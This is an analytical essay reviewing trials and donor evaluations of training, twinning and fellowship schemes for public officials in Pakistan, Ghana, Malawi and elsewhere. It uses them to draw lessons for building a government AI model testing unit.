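In a trial in Pakistan, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*) taught officials a more technical skill, judging whether a policy had caused a result. The trainees were new entrants to an elite part of the civil service, which takes about 200 people a year from the 15,000 who sit its exam. The paper's term for them, "deputy ministers", is misleading because they were neither politicians nor the second-in-command of ministries. They were still in training for jobs in which they would make policy, carry it out or advise ministers.

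Each recruit first chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains methods for finding cause and effect, including randomised trials. *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel, was the placebo. A lottery then decided which book each person got. Recruits who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose *Mindsight* had an 85% chance. By comparing people who had made the same choice, the researchers could separate the effect of the training from that of an existing interest in statistics.

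Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and the other applying it to their jobs. Four months after the books were assigned, each group attended an online session with a recorded lecture by one of its book's authors, presentations by the writers of the best essays, and a discussion. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the best essays won vouchers worth $80 to $150. Because the placebo group had similar work, attention and prizes, the differences in results probably came from the content.

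The econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy on the academy's own exams, taken four to six months after the workshop. If scores follow a bell curve, the average econometrics trainee would be ahead of about 79% of the placebo group in research methods and 69% in public policy. Scores for teamwork, which the book doesn't teach, did not change.

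The research-methods exam covered hypothesis testing and regression, so the larger gain mainly shows that people had learned and remembered related material. The sample was also small. With two groups of 100, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.4 standard deviations. Mehmood and colleagues give a lower threshold of 0.23, and adjusting for earlier exam scores can reduce the threshold. The exam gains exceed both figures, but their exact size is uncertain, and the researchers call for replications.

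The training also changed what evidence the recruits said they wanted. Six months after the books were assigned, the researchers asked how much public money they would spend on information about treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. The econometrics group would spend roughly $5,000 to $8,500 more than the placebo group on results from a randomised trial, and about a third less on a simple comparison of schools with and without treatment. The two groups valued advice from senior officials about equally.

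The recruits then chose between a deworming programme and school computer labs. The researchers recommended the labs to avoid steering people towards deworming, the choice they expected from the econometrics group. They then showed everyone a trial that found deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among econometrics trainees who had expected a smaller effect, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The placebo group hardly changed its beliefs.

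This supports Kumar's argument for training the officials who commission and read evidence, as well as those who produce it. But the recruits were answering survey questions and had no programme to run. Being persuaded by one study is also not always good judgement, since the results of a randomised trial in one place may not apply in another.

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), a later registration by the same researchers, lists outcomes closer to real work. These are budget requests to the finance ministry for the first group, and the number of reminder letters sent and the tax collected for a second group of 300 tax officers. The researchers registered these plans in December 2022, more than a year after the listed end of the training and after the 2021 paper had reported the deworming choices. Registering this late gives less protection against choosing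 favourable outcomes than registering before the results are available.

### When behaviour fades before attitudes

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) followed traffic police in Ghana's Greater Accra region for longer. A lottery picked 21 of 32 police districts, and about half the officers in those districts attended two days of ethics training in April and May 2019. Duty rosters largely determined who was free to attend. The officers discussed why they had joined the police, what a good officer does and how they could support one another. Participants kept in touch through WhatsApp groups and received certificates and lapel pins at a ceremony that December.

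Twenty months after the training, the researchers telephoned officers and asked them to toss a coin four times. They paid 10 cedis, just under an hour's wage, for every tail an officer reported. Nobody could check an individual's tosses, but honest reports should average two tails, so a group that reports many more is cheating. Officers in the districts with training cheated less and had better attitudes towards citizens. The researchers found no reliable change in officers' willingness to report colleagues' misconduct.

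Police records suggest a shorter effect on officers' work. In the 17 districts with usable data, officers filed more cases and sent more of them to court, leading to more convictions and fines. Most of the increase came in the first three months, with some further improvement in the two months after the ceremony. These results are only suggestive, because the sample is small and half the officers covered by the district totals had no training.

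Harris and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the decline. The training may need reinforcement, since the WhatsApp groups were most active during those first three months. Superiors or colleagues may have resisted, and lower-ranked officers in the training districts were less likely to win promotion than similar officers elsewhere. Or drivers may have started obeying the law, leaving fewer offences to record, in which case the decline would indicate success.

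The researchers would have concluded from the survey and the coin game alone that the training was still working after 20 months. A donor that measures only trainees' attitudes could make the same mistake about an AI course if its graduates still believe in careful testing but have stopped doing it.

Other trials show that the result depends on the training. Harris and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chicago police in which training in decision-making reduced the use of force and discretionary arrests. They also cite a programme for community health workers in Pakistan that emphasised the purpose of the job and improved their work and patients' health. But in Guinea-Bissau, short videos about the importance of health workers' tasks had no effect.

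### What the trials did not measure

The Ghanaian ministries trial measured results up to 18 months after training, the police survey took place at 20 months, and the Pakistani study followed recruits for about six months. These periods are long enough to show whether people forget what they were taught, but too short to show whether an institution survives. In the earlier staffing example, even the unit losing people fastest still had enough staff a year after its last intake.

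It is also hard to tell from these results how many people left their jobs. Harris and colleagues reached 412 of the nearly 500 officers they had first surveyed, and lost a similar share with and without training. The similar losses make their estimates more trustworthy, but don't show how many of the missing officers had left the police and how many just didn't answer the phone. This gap matters less in a trial of attitudes than it does to a donor trying to build an institution, for whom the number of departures is one of the main results.

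These trials also do not test Becker's prediction that people with more marketable skills are more likely to leave. Ghana's civil servants had secure careers, and few employers would pay a police officer more for having an ethics certificate. Econometrics is the most marketable subject taught, but six months is a short time to observe whether new recruits change careers.

Most of the outcomes concern individuals. The main exception is the trial in Ghanaian ministries, where training improved divisions that already had staff, authority and work to do. Its results therefore do not show whether training would help a government set up a testing unit where none exists.

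## What donors' own evaluations of training and technical assistance found

Donors' evaluations cover far more programmes and countries than the randomised trials do, and they look at the ministries, central banks and tax offices that the help was meant to strengthen. But they usually have no comparison group, so an evaluator who finds that an office improved after a course can't say how much it would have improved without the course.

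In *Capacity Building in Africa* (2005), the World Bank's evaluators reviewed ten years in which the Bank lent about $9 billion for capacity building in the region and spent nearly $900 million more from grants and its own budget. They concluded that technical assistance and training, the Bank's traditional tools, had often failed to build lasting capacity in the public sector. Donors had tended to treat capacity as a by-product of other work. The evaluators recommended that the Bank reconsider what training was for, and they published a study of that question three years later.

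### How often training changed people's work

The World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) estimated that the Bank spent about $720 million a year on training in client countries. Most projects didn't record training costs separately, so the evaluators extrapolated from 179 that gave enough detail. More than 90% of the money went through investment projects, such as a health project that also trains nurses. The rest went through the World Bank Institute, a separate unit that taught about 80,000 people a year.

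The evaluators surveyed 548 former trainees in six countries. They also visited four countries to study 37 training programmes, 29 belonging to projects and eight to the Institute. After interviewing trainees, supervisors and policymakers, they rated each programme on the later steps of the results chain: learning, changes in work, and the capacity of the organisation.

Most trainees learned something. Among those who said the training had done little for their work, only about 8% said this was because they hadn't gained new knowledge. But much of the evidence on learning came from interviews, and the available test scores were less favourable. In 45 of the Institute's courses, average scores rose from 42.6% to 53.0%, and 22% of the courses produced no statistically significant gain.

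Changes in work were less common. Some 60% of project trainees and 50% of Institute trainees reported substantial improvements in key parts of their jobs. Many of the others reported smaller changes, but fewer than one in six of them could give an example when asked. The ratings from the field visits were similar:

| | Programmes studied | Enough evidence to rate | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in work, projects | 29 | 22 | 14 |
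| Changes in work, Institute | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisation's capacity, projects | 29 | 18 | 10 |
| Organisation's capacity, Institute | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The evaluators' best-known conclusion is that training strengthened organisations only about half the time. In the field studies, 21 of the 37 programmes had enough evidence to judge, and 11 of those were clear successes. The outcomes of the other 16 are unknown, so the success rate across all 37 could be anywhere from 30% to 73%.

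The Institute's one success is the case most similar to a new AI testing unit. Its partnership with Bangladesh's central bank helped create a policy analysis unit that was producing high-quality work when the evaluators visited. The bank's governor strongly supported the unit, and a related project and other donors paid for equipment, salary supplements and long-term technical advice. Training combined with this support can produce a working unit, but it is unclear from this case how much the training contributed.

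### Why trainees did not use what they had learned

More than 90% of the surveyed trainees found their course interesting and the lecturers good, so a satisfaction form would not have revealed most of the problems.

The most common problem was lack of relevance. Among trainees who reported less than a substantial effect on their work, 44% of those from projects and 57% of those from the Institute said what they had learned had little to do with important parts of their job. Sometimes the wrong people had attended. Travel allowances could make a place on a course a reward, and one trainee in Bangladesh estimated that only 30% of the participants needed the training for their work, while 30% were there to represent their ministries and 40% to "fill seats".

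Courses were also short and offered little practice. The Institute's median course lasted three days, while those of Japan's aid agency averaged two months. Only 43% of project trainees and 53% of Institute trainees said their course had given significant time to exercises or projects. In three days, a trainee could learn why evaluators keep a set of questions back for the final run, but would hardly have time to write the questions, run them and work out why the scores look wrong.

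Follow-up after the course was uneven. The evaluators found it adequate in 14 of the 26 project programmes where they could rate it, and in two of six at the Institute. They cite studies of training at Xerox in which people lost 87% of their improvement in skills when nobody coached them afterwards. The losses were generally much smaller for knowledge than for skills. If the same is true of AI evaluation, follow-up matters more for reading transcripts or drawing out a model's abilities than for remembering the formula for a standard error.

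Some courses asked participants to write a plan for applying what they had learned, as the trial in Ghana's ministries did. A plan shows only what participants intended to do, so a donor that just counts plans won't find out whether anyone carried them out. The researchers in Ghana also audited office files. Japan's aid agency requires organisations with which it has long partnerships to commit to implementing their trainees' plans.

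Many trainees went back to workplaces where they could not use their new skills. More than a third of those who tried to apply their training lacked the material resources to do so, including laboratory staff in Tunisia who had no suitable equipment. In the World Bank survey, support from managers and colleagues was the factor most closely linked to success. The electronics company Motorola had similarly noticed that employees' answers to questions such as whether their manager knew what they had been taught predicted a course's success better than their opinions of its content did.

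In Burkina Faso, a project trained government personnel managers to assess staff performance long before the government decided to introduce such assessments, so the managers had no use for the skill when they returned to work. A regulator could face the same problem if its staff learned to test AI models before it had a computing budget or the legal power to demand access to the models.

Another project in Burkina Faso may have made teaching worse by replacing the standard two-year course for new teachers with one year of preparation and further training on the job. The on-the-job sessions didn't match teachers' needs, and attendance was low. A review halfway through the project found that the quality of teaching had fallen and attributed the decline to the change.

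The evaluators also warned, in line with Becker's theory, that training public employees can weaken their organisation if other employers want to hire them. They suggested salary bonuses and a local institution that could keep training replacements.

### One project with two results

In Bangladesh, a single project to diversify exports paid for two training programmes, and the evaluators rated one poor and the other good.

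| | Tariff Commission | National Board of Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Analysing trade data and policy | Using new customs software |
| Trainer | A foreign consulting firm | The UN's trade and development agency |
| Preparation | Too little consultation with the commission | The trainer knew how experienced the trainees were |
| Teaching | Very theoretical | Many practical exercises |
| Leadership | Changed often and was not committed to reform | The board's own staff coordinated the training |
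| Afterwards | Too little help applying the lessons | Two years of support in the office, then remote support for as long as the board uses the software |
| Rating for changes in work | Poor | Good |

Both programmes were part of the same project in the same country, so neither the country nor the donor explains the difference in results. The World Bank evaluators credited better design and a more committed client, but conceded that learning to use software was also the simpler task. The two programmes differed in every row of the table, so nobody can tell from this pair which difference mattered most.

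AI evaluation includes both kinds of task. Running an existing set of questions through free testing software is like the customs job, while deciding what a result means for a government contract is more like the Tariff Commission's work. A donor that sees trainees using the software confidently should not assume they can also interpret the results.

### What the Bank's managers said

The Bank's managers agreed to write guidance on designing training and to keep a list of experts who could help project teams. They declined to settle the Institute's role as part of this review, and they had "serious reservations" about the evidence.

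Their strongest point was that only 23% of the trainees approached had answered the survey, and only 11% in Mexico. About 55% of those who answered reported a substantial effect on their work. If none of the people who didn't answer had benefited, the true share would be about 13%, and if all of them had, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share depends heavily on the people who didn't answer. Trainees who had changed jobs were probably among the hardest to reach, and they matter most for judging whether an institution kept its skills.

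The managers also objected that some events were meant to inform officials about policy options, not to change how they worked. They complained too that the evaluators gave no standard for a good result, such as the success rate of another organisation's training. The evaluators replied that no international benchmark existed. Some members of the board committee that discussed the study thought half was quite a good result for such difficult work.

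The evaluators responded to criticism of their data by saying that they had drawn on several kinds of evidence, including interviews, documents and the Institute's own surveys. Agreement between sources is reassuring when each is likely to be wrong in a different way, but most of the evidence on changes in work came from the memories and opinions of people involved in the training, who may all have tended to overstate its value.

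The evaluators were judging their own employer, the Bank, but their unit reported to its board instead of its managers. The unit's head recused himself from this study because he had once run the Institute. The evaluators published an unwelcome finding alongside the managers' objections, so there is little sign that loyalty to the Bank softened their conclusions.

Poor records were a bigger obstacle to these evaluations than conflicts of interest. The evaluators checked the final reports of 38 projects in which training was important. Of these, 35 gave the number of people trained, but only six reported what trainees had learned and only ten reported changes in their performance.

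The figure of one half is therefore a rough estimate. There is better evidence for a gap between what trainees learned and what they used, because it appears in both the survey and the field visits, and trainees gave specific reasons for it.

### Whether the recipients wanted the change

Donors use "country ownership" to mean the commitment of the people who must pay for, run and defend a reform. In the 2008 field studies, the World Bank evaluators rated the government's commitment highly in 16 of the 20 project programmes they could rate in Mexico and Tunisia, but in only three of nine in Bangladesh and Burkina Faso. Mexico and Tunisia were borrowing the money, while Bangladesh and Burkina Faso received grants. This fits Elliot Berg's argument that governments have little reason to question free help. But Mexico and Tunisia also had more capable public sectors, and the evaluators did not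 test whether paying for the training explained the difference in commitment.

A later study, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Elements That Enhance Institutional Capacity Development in World Bank Projects* (2023), gives ownership more weight. The evaluators reviewed 64 of their own reports on 32 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and extracted 749 passages about changes in institutional capacity. They marked each passage as a success or a difficulty, then compared the share of successes with the overall rating of the project or country programme. Successes made up at least 70% of the passages in 66% of cases rated moderately satisfactory or better, but in only 10% of cases with lower ratings.

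The evaluators sorted the passages into three groups. Passages about the ownership of interest groups, meaning people and organisations that try to influence policy, had a strong and statistically significant correlation with ratings. Passages about how organisations were arranged had a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant, and the evaluators found no correlation for those about policy reform. They did not include training as a separate category, and considered individual skills only where these had led to wider institutional results, so the study can't show that ownership matters more than training.

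The correlation is also weak evidence that ownership causes success. The ratings and the descriptions of ownership come from the same reports, by the same institution. An evaluator who already knows that a project failed may attribute the failure to weak commitment, and one who knows it succeeded may remember the minister as a strong supporter. The correlation would then reflect how evaluators write. Success could also produce ownership, since a project that is going well attracts supporters, or a stable government might produce both.

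The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group acknowledged some of these limits, calling outcome ratings "a blunt instrument" and suggesting a larger study that would control for other influences, such as the quality of the project's leader. A more convincing test would score commitment before a project began and have people who did not know the scores judge the results several years later.

One of the study's examples shows that commitment can also fade. A land project in Malawi computerised 32 land registries and cut the time for processing a property transfer from nine months to four. The government put in extra money, and the project was rated satisfactory. But the government's growth strategy for 2012 to 2016 left out land reform, and the work was hard to sustain after the project closed. The evaluators also found that relying on a single leader, often from the government, held back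 reforms. An AI testing unit that relied on one minister's support would face a similar risk if that minister were replaced.

### The IMF's satisfied clients

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) spends about a third of its administrative budget on advice and training for finance ministries, central banks, tax authorities and statistics offices. Much of this work is technical, and the recipients are existing institutions with legal duties, so they start from better conditions than a new AI testing unit would.

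*The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined the Fund's training and technical assistance from 2012 to 2020 and judged it "relevant, valued, and broadly effective". The evaluators drew on surveys, project ratings, earlier evaluations and 19 country case studies, and found the case studies the most useful.

In a survey reported in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020*, 93% of respondents from countries that had received a lot of help agreed that projects met their near-term objectives. As many as 90% agreed that the help had a lasting effect on their institutions.

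The Fund's project ratings were less favourable than the survey results. Projects had largely or fully achieved 62% of their objectives and 55% of their more specific outcomes. The survey and the ratings measure different things, since an official can value a project that missed some of its targets. Many projects also lacked complete ratings, and the evaluators thought their case studies suggested somewhat more success than the ratings did. Even so, a donor relying only on the survey would have concluded that nearly everything worked.

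The 90% figure is the least reliable because the IMF had no measurements to check it against. Its rating system was not designed to follow results after a project formally ended, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found "no attempt to measure progress in capacity" within the organisations that received help. The IMF could say whether a tax project had met its targets, but it had no system for showing whether the tax authority had become better at its job.

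In Moldova, IMF advisers were broadly effective on technical matters such as statistics and central bank governance, but they did not deal with pay, motivation and staff retention across the public sector. Much of the capacity built during the projects was later lost, and the Fund had to provide the same help again. Ratings given at the end of each project could have recorded two successes without showing the loss between them. Measuring the organisation's capacity over ten years would have shown that loss.

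Georgia and Sri Lanka offer better evidence on ownership than the World Bank's correlation, because the evaluators could see what happened when outside pressure stopped. Both countries received a lot of advice, and IMF loan programmes gave them a financial reason to follow it for most of the period. Both made progress during the programmes. Afterwards, Georgia continued with the agreed plans, while Sri Lanka went back on the reforms it had never really wanted. The two countries differ in many ways, but the timing supports the view that financial incentives can secure temporary cooperation without creating commitment.

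The evaluators called ownership the key determinant of success, yet found that the IMF had done little to measure it. Unlike some other providers, the IMF did not ask governments to approve the terms of a project or say how they would support its experts. For an AI testing unit, a useful early sign of ownership would be the ministry approving a salaried post and a computing budget before the course starts. Both cost the ministry money, so they are better evidence of commitment than a letter of support.

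More assistance did not always produce better results. In Liberia, pressure to deliver led IMF staff to increase their work sharply, even though local institutions had trouble absorbing it. In Somalia, where state institutions were being rebuilt almost from nothing, staff set modest goals and met many of them. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that some recipients elsewhere wanted more follow-up after projects had formally ended.

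### Three years later in Central Asia

An outside evaluation of CCAMTAC, an IMF regional centre, gives some idea of whether the measurement gap closed. The centre opened in February 2021 and serves nine countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia, including Mongolia. It should be a favourable case, because the 2022 evaluators had found some evidence that help was more effective when delivered through regional centres and resident advisers.

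The accounting firm BDO wrote the IMF's *External Mid-Term Evaluation of CCAMTAC* (2025), which covers the centre's work up to September 2024. BDO used documents, interviews and online surveys, and looked closely at a sample of 24 projects. It concluded that the centre had made a strong contribution in almost all its member countries and areas of work. The main exception was tax administration, where some authorities had shown little interest.

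BDO doubted whether the gains would last, mostly because staff turnover at the recipient institutions was high. To keep knowledge in the institution after people leave, it proposed making written procedures a standard product of long projects, training larger and more varied groups of staff, and getting formal assurances from governments about stable staffing and succession. An AI testing unit could use the same measures, though its manuals would need frequent revision as models and methods change.

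BDO also found that the centre had assessed learning only in isolated cases, and gave high priority to a formal check of what each institution could do before and after the centre's help. The IMF's evaluators had reported that the Fund did not measure capacity at this level in 2022, so the problem had persisted, at least at this centre. The lack of such a check also weakens BDO's own judgement that institutions had "clearly benefitted", which rests heavily on interviews, surveys and project documents, much as the World Bank's findings had 17 years earlier.

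The check can be simple. Before training a ministry's AI evaluation team, a donor could give it an unfamiliar model and a fixed budget, and ask for a short report on one risk. A year after the training, the donor could repeat the exercise with a different model and whoever worked there by then. Assessors would mark both reports without knowing which came first. Similar ministries still waiting for training could do the same exercise, which would show how much teams improved without it. If the trained people had all left, the second report would show whether they had passed anything on.

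In a draft plan for its next phase, CCAMTAC states that its strategy incorporates BDO's recommendations, and it highlights the one on staff turnover. Representatives of the member countries, donors and the IMF met in Bishkek in June 2026 and reviewed progress in carrying out the recommendations, according to CCAMTAC's *Newsletter May – July* (2026). The newsletter's account of the meeting does not give before-and-after results for any institution.

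## Twinning and resident foreign experts

Many of the World Bank's trainees had no help applying what they had learned once they were back at work. Twinning and resident-expert schemes address this by bringing experts to teach in the workplace, often for years. But the experts may end up doing the job themselves, and the work may stop when they leave.

### How a twinning project runs

The European Union has run hundreds of these partnerships under a single set of rules, laid out in the European Commission's *Twinning Manual* (2022). The Commission started its Twinning programme in 1998 to prepare prospective members to apply EU law. It later opened the programme to neighbouring countries and, in 2020, to partner countries further away. An African health ministry could now in principle ask for a project on testing AI, if the subject fell within a policy area where the EU and the ministry's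 government had agreed to cooperate.

The institution that wants help first describes the results it needs. Public bodies in EU member states send in proposals, and the institution normally chooses between them. The winning body signs a grant contract with whoever manages the money, either the EU's delegation in the country or an office of the country's government. The two institutions then sign a joint work plan.

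A resident twinning adviser moves to the host institution for the whole project. The adviser is usually a serving official who keeps their job and salary at home, and the project reimburses their employer. Within six weeks of arriving, the adviser drafts a plan for at least the first six months, with a starting point and targets. Visiting specialists from the home country's public service do most of the teaching. They run workshops, train staff and draft documents with them. Each side names a leader for each agreed result, and a steering committee reviews progress every quarter.

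Both partners commit to "mandatory results", which must be concrete changes in how the host works. In the clinic case, a suitable result might be that the ministry's own staff had tested two chatbots in Swahili and delivered reports that the purchasing office used. Twenty officials attending a workshop would count only as an activity. If a contract ends early without the results, the Commission can ask for its money back.

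By the end of a twinning project, the new unit or procedure must work under the host's sole responsibility. The Commission expects trained officials to train their colleagues, and the host to find ways of keeping those officials in their posts, such as incentives, written agreements or manuals. A manual can preserve some of what a departing official knew, but only incentives address Becker's problem of trained staff leaving for better pay.

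A review team should return 6 to 15 months after the project to check whether the results have lasted. That is early to look for staff losses. If a quarter of the trained staff left each year, as in the worse of the two invented units earlier, about 87% would remain after six months, 70% after fifteen months and 24% after five years. A project could therefore pass its review and later lose most of the staff it trained.

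In the rules, the Commission recommends Twinning for host institutions that already understand the relevant standards, have decided what kind of system they want, and have set aside money and people. It also asks for enough staff, agreement from management and well-advanced reforms in *What is Twinning?*, its short introduction for applicants. A government with no AI testing unit would struggle to meet these conditions.

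### What the EU's projects left behind

The European Commission's *Second Generation Twinning* (2004), an early review, found very mixed results. Consultants collected ratings of 86 projects in countries that were about to join the EU or hoped to, and about 40% of the ratings for effectiveness and efficiency were negative. Some projects were still running, so their ratings were partly forecasts. The consultants also saw performance improving as people gained experience with the method.

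They were more worried about whether the results would last, and warned that without wider civil service reform, Twinning risked building elaborate structures "on very shaky foundations". The problem was worst for tasks shared by several ministries, such as managing and checking farm subsidies. Testing a clinic's chatbot is a smaller job, but it also depends on cooperation, because the testers, the doctors and the purchasing office may report to different people.

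The consultants still judged Twinning essential, because private firms lacked the necessary expertise in EU law. They thought ordinary technical assistance could be better for narrow tasks that required precisely defined skills, but preferred Twinning for complicated tasks that involved several parts of an administration.

Fifteen years later, another group of consultants reviewed a much larger programme in the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Twinning instrument in the period 2010-2017* (2019), which covers 527 projects in 20 countries, worth €556.1 million. Of these, 94 were a smaller version called Twinning Light, which cost about €220,000 on average, compared with about €1.2 million for full projects.

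Most of the projects the consultants examined appeared to have achieved their mandatory results and strengthened the host in its field. Evidence of long-term impact was "more elusive", especially in complex sectors where many other things affected the outcome, but the consultants cautioned that this did not mean there had been no impact. They also found poor monitoring during projects and a lack of follow-up afterwards, so nobody had collected much of the evidence needed to settle the question.

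Countries hoping to join the EU had an unusual reason to keep what they built, because they would have to apply EU law as members and would still need the work after the adviser left. This could make Twinning look better than it would in a field without such a deadline. Of the programme's 527 projects, 272 were in countries on the path to membership and 255 were in neighbouring countries that had no such offer at the time. If legal duties matter, more of the results should have survived in the first group, but checking this would require someone to go back to finished projects in both.

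In a doctoral study at Central European University, Roch argues that the host institution's staffing, motivation and pay, along with political stability, helped explain why some Twinning projects coped better than others with disagreements about their purpose. The 2019 consultants concluded that Twinning worked best when it met a well-defined practical need, formed part of a wider reform and built on some existing capacity. Both suggest that donors should use partnerships to improve functioning offices, and be less confident that partnerships can create new ones.

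The supply of partners was also shrinking. Governments with tight budgets had become less willing to lose key staff for several years, and some requests attracted one proposal or none. A host with little choice may have to accept a partner whose system doesn't suit it.

### Eleven years in Malawi's statistics office

National statistics offices are a useful comparison for AI testing because they do recurring technical work with methods that are much the same everywhere. From 2004 to 2015, Statistics Norway worked with Malawi's National Statistical Office on most main types of official statistics, including the national accounts, which measure the size of the economy.

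Hobbelstad Simpson and Wold (2015), who took part in that work, report in *Building national capacity for monitoring the economic development in an African country* that the first assessment found the office needed better technical methods and needed to build up and keep enough staff. Norwegian visitors could teach the methods directly, but staffing also depended on what Malawi's government could pay and whom it chose to hire.

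A review partway through a later phase of the programme found that the teaching had worked. *Mid-Term Review Statistics for the Malawi Growth and Development Strategy*, produced for Norway's aid agency, Norad, rates the statisticians' ability to produce figures for tracking development goals as very good. But it also describes them as often overloaded with other tasks, which can cause even an office with excellent staff to miss its deadlines. A ministry could easily divert its two trained AI testers to routine IT support in the same way.

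The OECD presents the Malawi partnership as a success and credits Norway's willingness to stay for long periods, often 15 years or more. It cites a 2015 external evaluation, which found that capacity had improved and judged the improvement "moderately sustainable". That is a fairly modest verdict after eleven years of support. The partnership ended the same year, so the evaluators were predicting whether the improvement would last before the office had worked for long on its own.

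The evaluation was part of Itad's wider *Evaluation of Norwegian Support to Capacity Development*, which covered 19 projects in nine countries. The evaluators studied eleven projects through fieldwork in Malawi, Mozambique and Vietnam, and the other eight from documents alone. They compared what happened in each case with a general theory of how capacity grows, which the Norwegian, Swedish and Danish aid agencies had developed together. Using the same theory for every case makes it harder to invent a new explanation for each result.

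A partnership between the Finnish and Tanzanian tax authorities received a more favourable assessment. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Project evaluation of the Technical Assistance to Tanzania Revenue Authority* calls it a successful model that laid a solid foundation for long-term improvement, and partly credits the Tanzanian authority's strong commitment. The long-term improvement is still a forecast, however, and much of what the IMF's advisers built in Moldova did not last.

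Malawi's experience suggests that a serious partnership may take a decade, which is a problem for AI because testing methods change quickly. National accounts methods change slowly, so a statistician trained in 2004 could still use much of the same knowledge in 2015. Someone who learned to test language models in 2023 has already had to learn new methods for AI agents that can use software and work for hours. A long AI partnership would have to keep updating what it taught and leave the host able to learn new methods without its partner.

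### Filling a gap or building capacity

The ODI Fellowship Scheme places one outsider in a government office without the support of a partner institution. ODI, a London think tank, recruits economists and statisticians early in their careers and sends them to poorer countries for two years. The scheme started with three fellows in 1963, posted 34 in 2005 and 59 in 2015, and was still recruiting for 2026. ODI Global's *ODI Fellowship Scheme 2026* puts the total number of fellows at more than 1,300.

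Continued demand from governments may well be a sign of respect for ODI's fellows, as ODI believes, but a ministry that asks for its fifth fellow in a row may also never have learned to do the work itself. The number of foreigners placed measures the size of the scheme, so to measure capacity a donor would need to count the local staff in the same office who could do the same job, over many years.

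The consultancy Ecorys (2021) evaluated the scheme for the UK's foreign ministry, which provided 86% of the scheme's £23 million budget between 2015 and 2020. The budget supported 266 fellows in 37 countries, or about £86,000 each. The evaluators conducted 120 interviews, studied four countries closely, and surveyed fellows (79% replied) and their supervisors (55% replied).

St Clair, Agusti Strid and colleagues found that the people involved in the ODI fellowship scheme disagreed about what a fellow was for. In their full report, they trace this to different aims at the top of the scheme. ODI's official aims were to supply economists where local capacity had gaps and to give those economists experience. The UK government wanted fellows to strengthen the institution they worked in so that it could manage without them.

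In the clinic case, an adviser could write the Swahili questions with a translator, run the chatbot and deliver an excellent report. That would fill a gap, but building capacity means leaving behind officials who can test the next chatbot alone. This is slower, and the first few reports will probably be worse, so a minister who needs an answer within days will prefer that the adviser do the work.

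Four examples from Ecorys' *Evaluation of the ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021) show how different the results could be:

| Host | What the fellow did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda's new debt department | Built a database of domestic debt in the first year, then taught colleagues every week in the second | A working domestic debt team that no longer needed a fellow |
| Shan State, Myanmar | Two fellows trained local officials and designed a property tax formula with them | A formula still in use in 2021, and an official able to teach it to other towns |
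| Guinea-Bissau's Covid-19 emergency centre | Set up its secretariat, ran daily meetings and helped create a patient database | Automated laboratory reports and an online system for test results |
| Rwanda's government | Showed, with colleagues, that planners had overestimated future demand for electricity | A target for investment in power stations cut by half |

Uganda is the clearest case of capacity-building. The fellow spent the first year building a working system and the second teaching others to run it. The ministry had already created the department and hired the young economists she trained, so she did not have to persuade anyone that Uganda should manage its debt.

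In Guinea-Bissau, the fellow mainly did urgent work, which made more sense in the first weeks of a pandemic than designing a course. The Rwandan case was valuable because a better decision about power stations could save money for years, even if nobody in the ministry learned to make the forecasts behind it. As St Clair and colleagues point out, fellows can have a lasting effect through good policies without building lasting capacity.

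Likewise, if a foreign expert discovers that an AI chatbot tells stroke patients to stay at home, patients benefit regardless of who ran the test. A donor can reasonably pay for such tests, but should record them as evaluations done for the ministry, not as evidence that the ministry can now evaluate AI.

Across the whole scheme, Ecorys found strong evidence that fellows improved the abilities of the individuals and teams around them, some evidence that they strengthened systems and institutions, and "only modest evidence" that their contributions could last. High staff turnover was one reason, since colleagues who had learned from a fellow often left too. Contributions were more likely to last when fellows worked with local staff, gave structured training, improved systems already in use and left teaching materials behind.

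Management at the host also mattered. In 12 countries, at least half the fellows surveyed said poor line management had significantly limited their work. Some arrived to find that nobody had prepared any work for them. ODI had not done enough to check whether each ministry really wanted the skills it was about to receive, the same problem Berg saw in technical assistance nearly thirty years earlier.

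The way the scheme pays fellows partly solves this problem. The host ministry pays what it would pay a local official with similar education and experience, and ODI tops that up to £21,000 in the first year and £23,000 in the second, along with housing, travel and insurance. The ministry therefore spends some of its own money, unlike one that receives a free consultant. Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste pay the full cost, which is stronger evidence of demand. But when a subsidised fellow leaves, the ministry can offer a successor only the local salary.

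More than 80% of the fellows went on to careers in international development, and ODI keeps records of where they work. It made little consistent effort to measure what happened to the ministries. The scheme's best long-term data are therefore about the foreigners it sent, although a donor interested in capacity would want to know how their local colleagues did after the fellows left.

### What these cases can establish

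A good case study can show how a result came about. In Uganda, an investigator could check that the department had no debt database before the fellow came, that she built one, that colleagues attended her weekly classes, and that they later ran the system without her. If any of these turned out to be false, the claim that she built the team's capacity would be doubtful. Ecorys used this kind of method, called contribution analysis, which sets out the expected steps from an activity to its result and tests the evidence for each one.

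The method can't show what Uganda would have done without her. The finance ministry needed to manage a growing debt and had already hired staff, so it might have found another trainer or learned more slowly on its own. If ODI had more good requests than fellows, it could assign fellows by lottery, as in the Ghanaian trials, and compare the governments that received one with those that didn't, though some governments would dislike a lottery.

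The case also cannot show how often fellowships turn out this way, because the Ugandan story comes from a set of showcase examples. The evaluators did choose their four study countries partly to include places where the scheme seemed to work badly, which makes their general conclusions more credible. But when Ecorys graded how well the scheme was run, "strong" evidence meant many stories or sources, not a measured effect.

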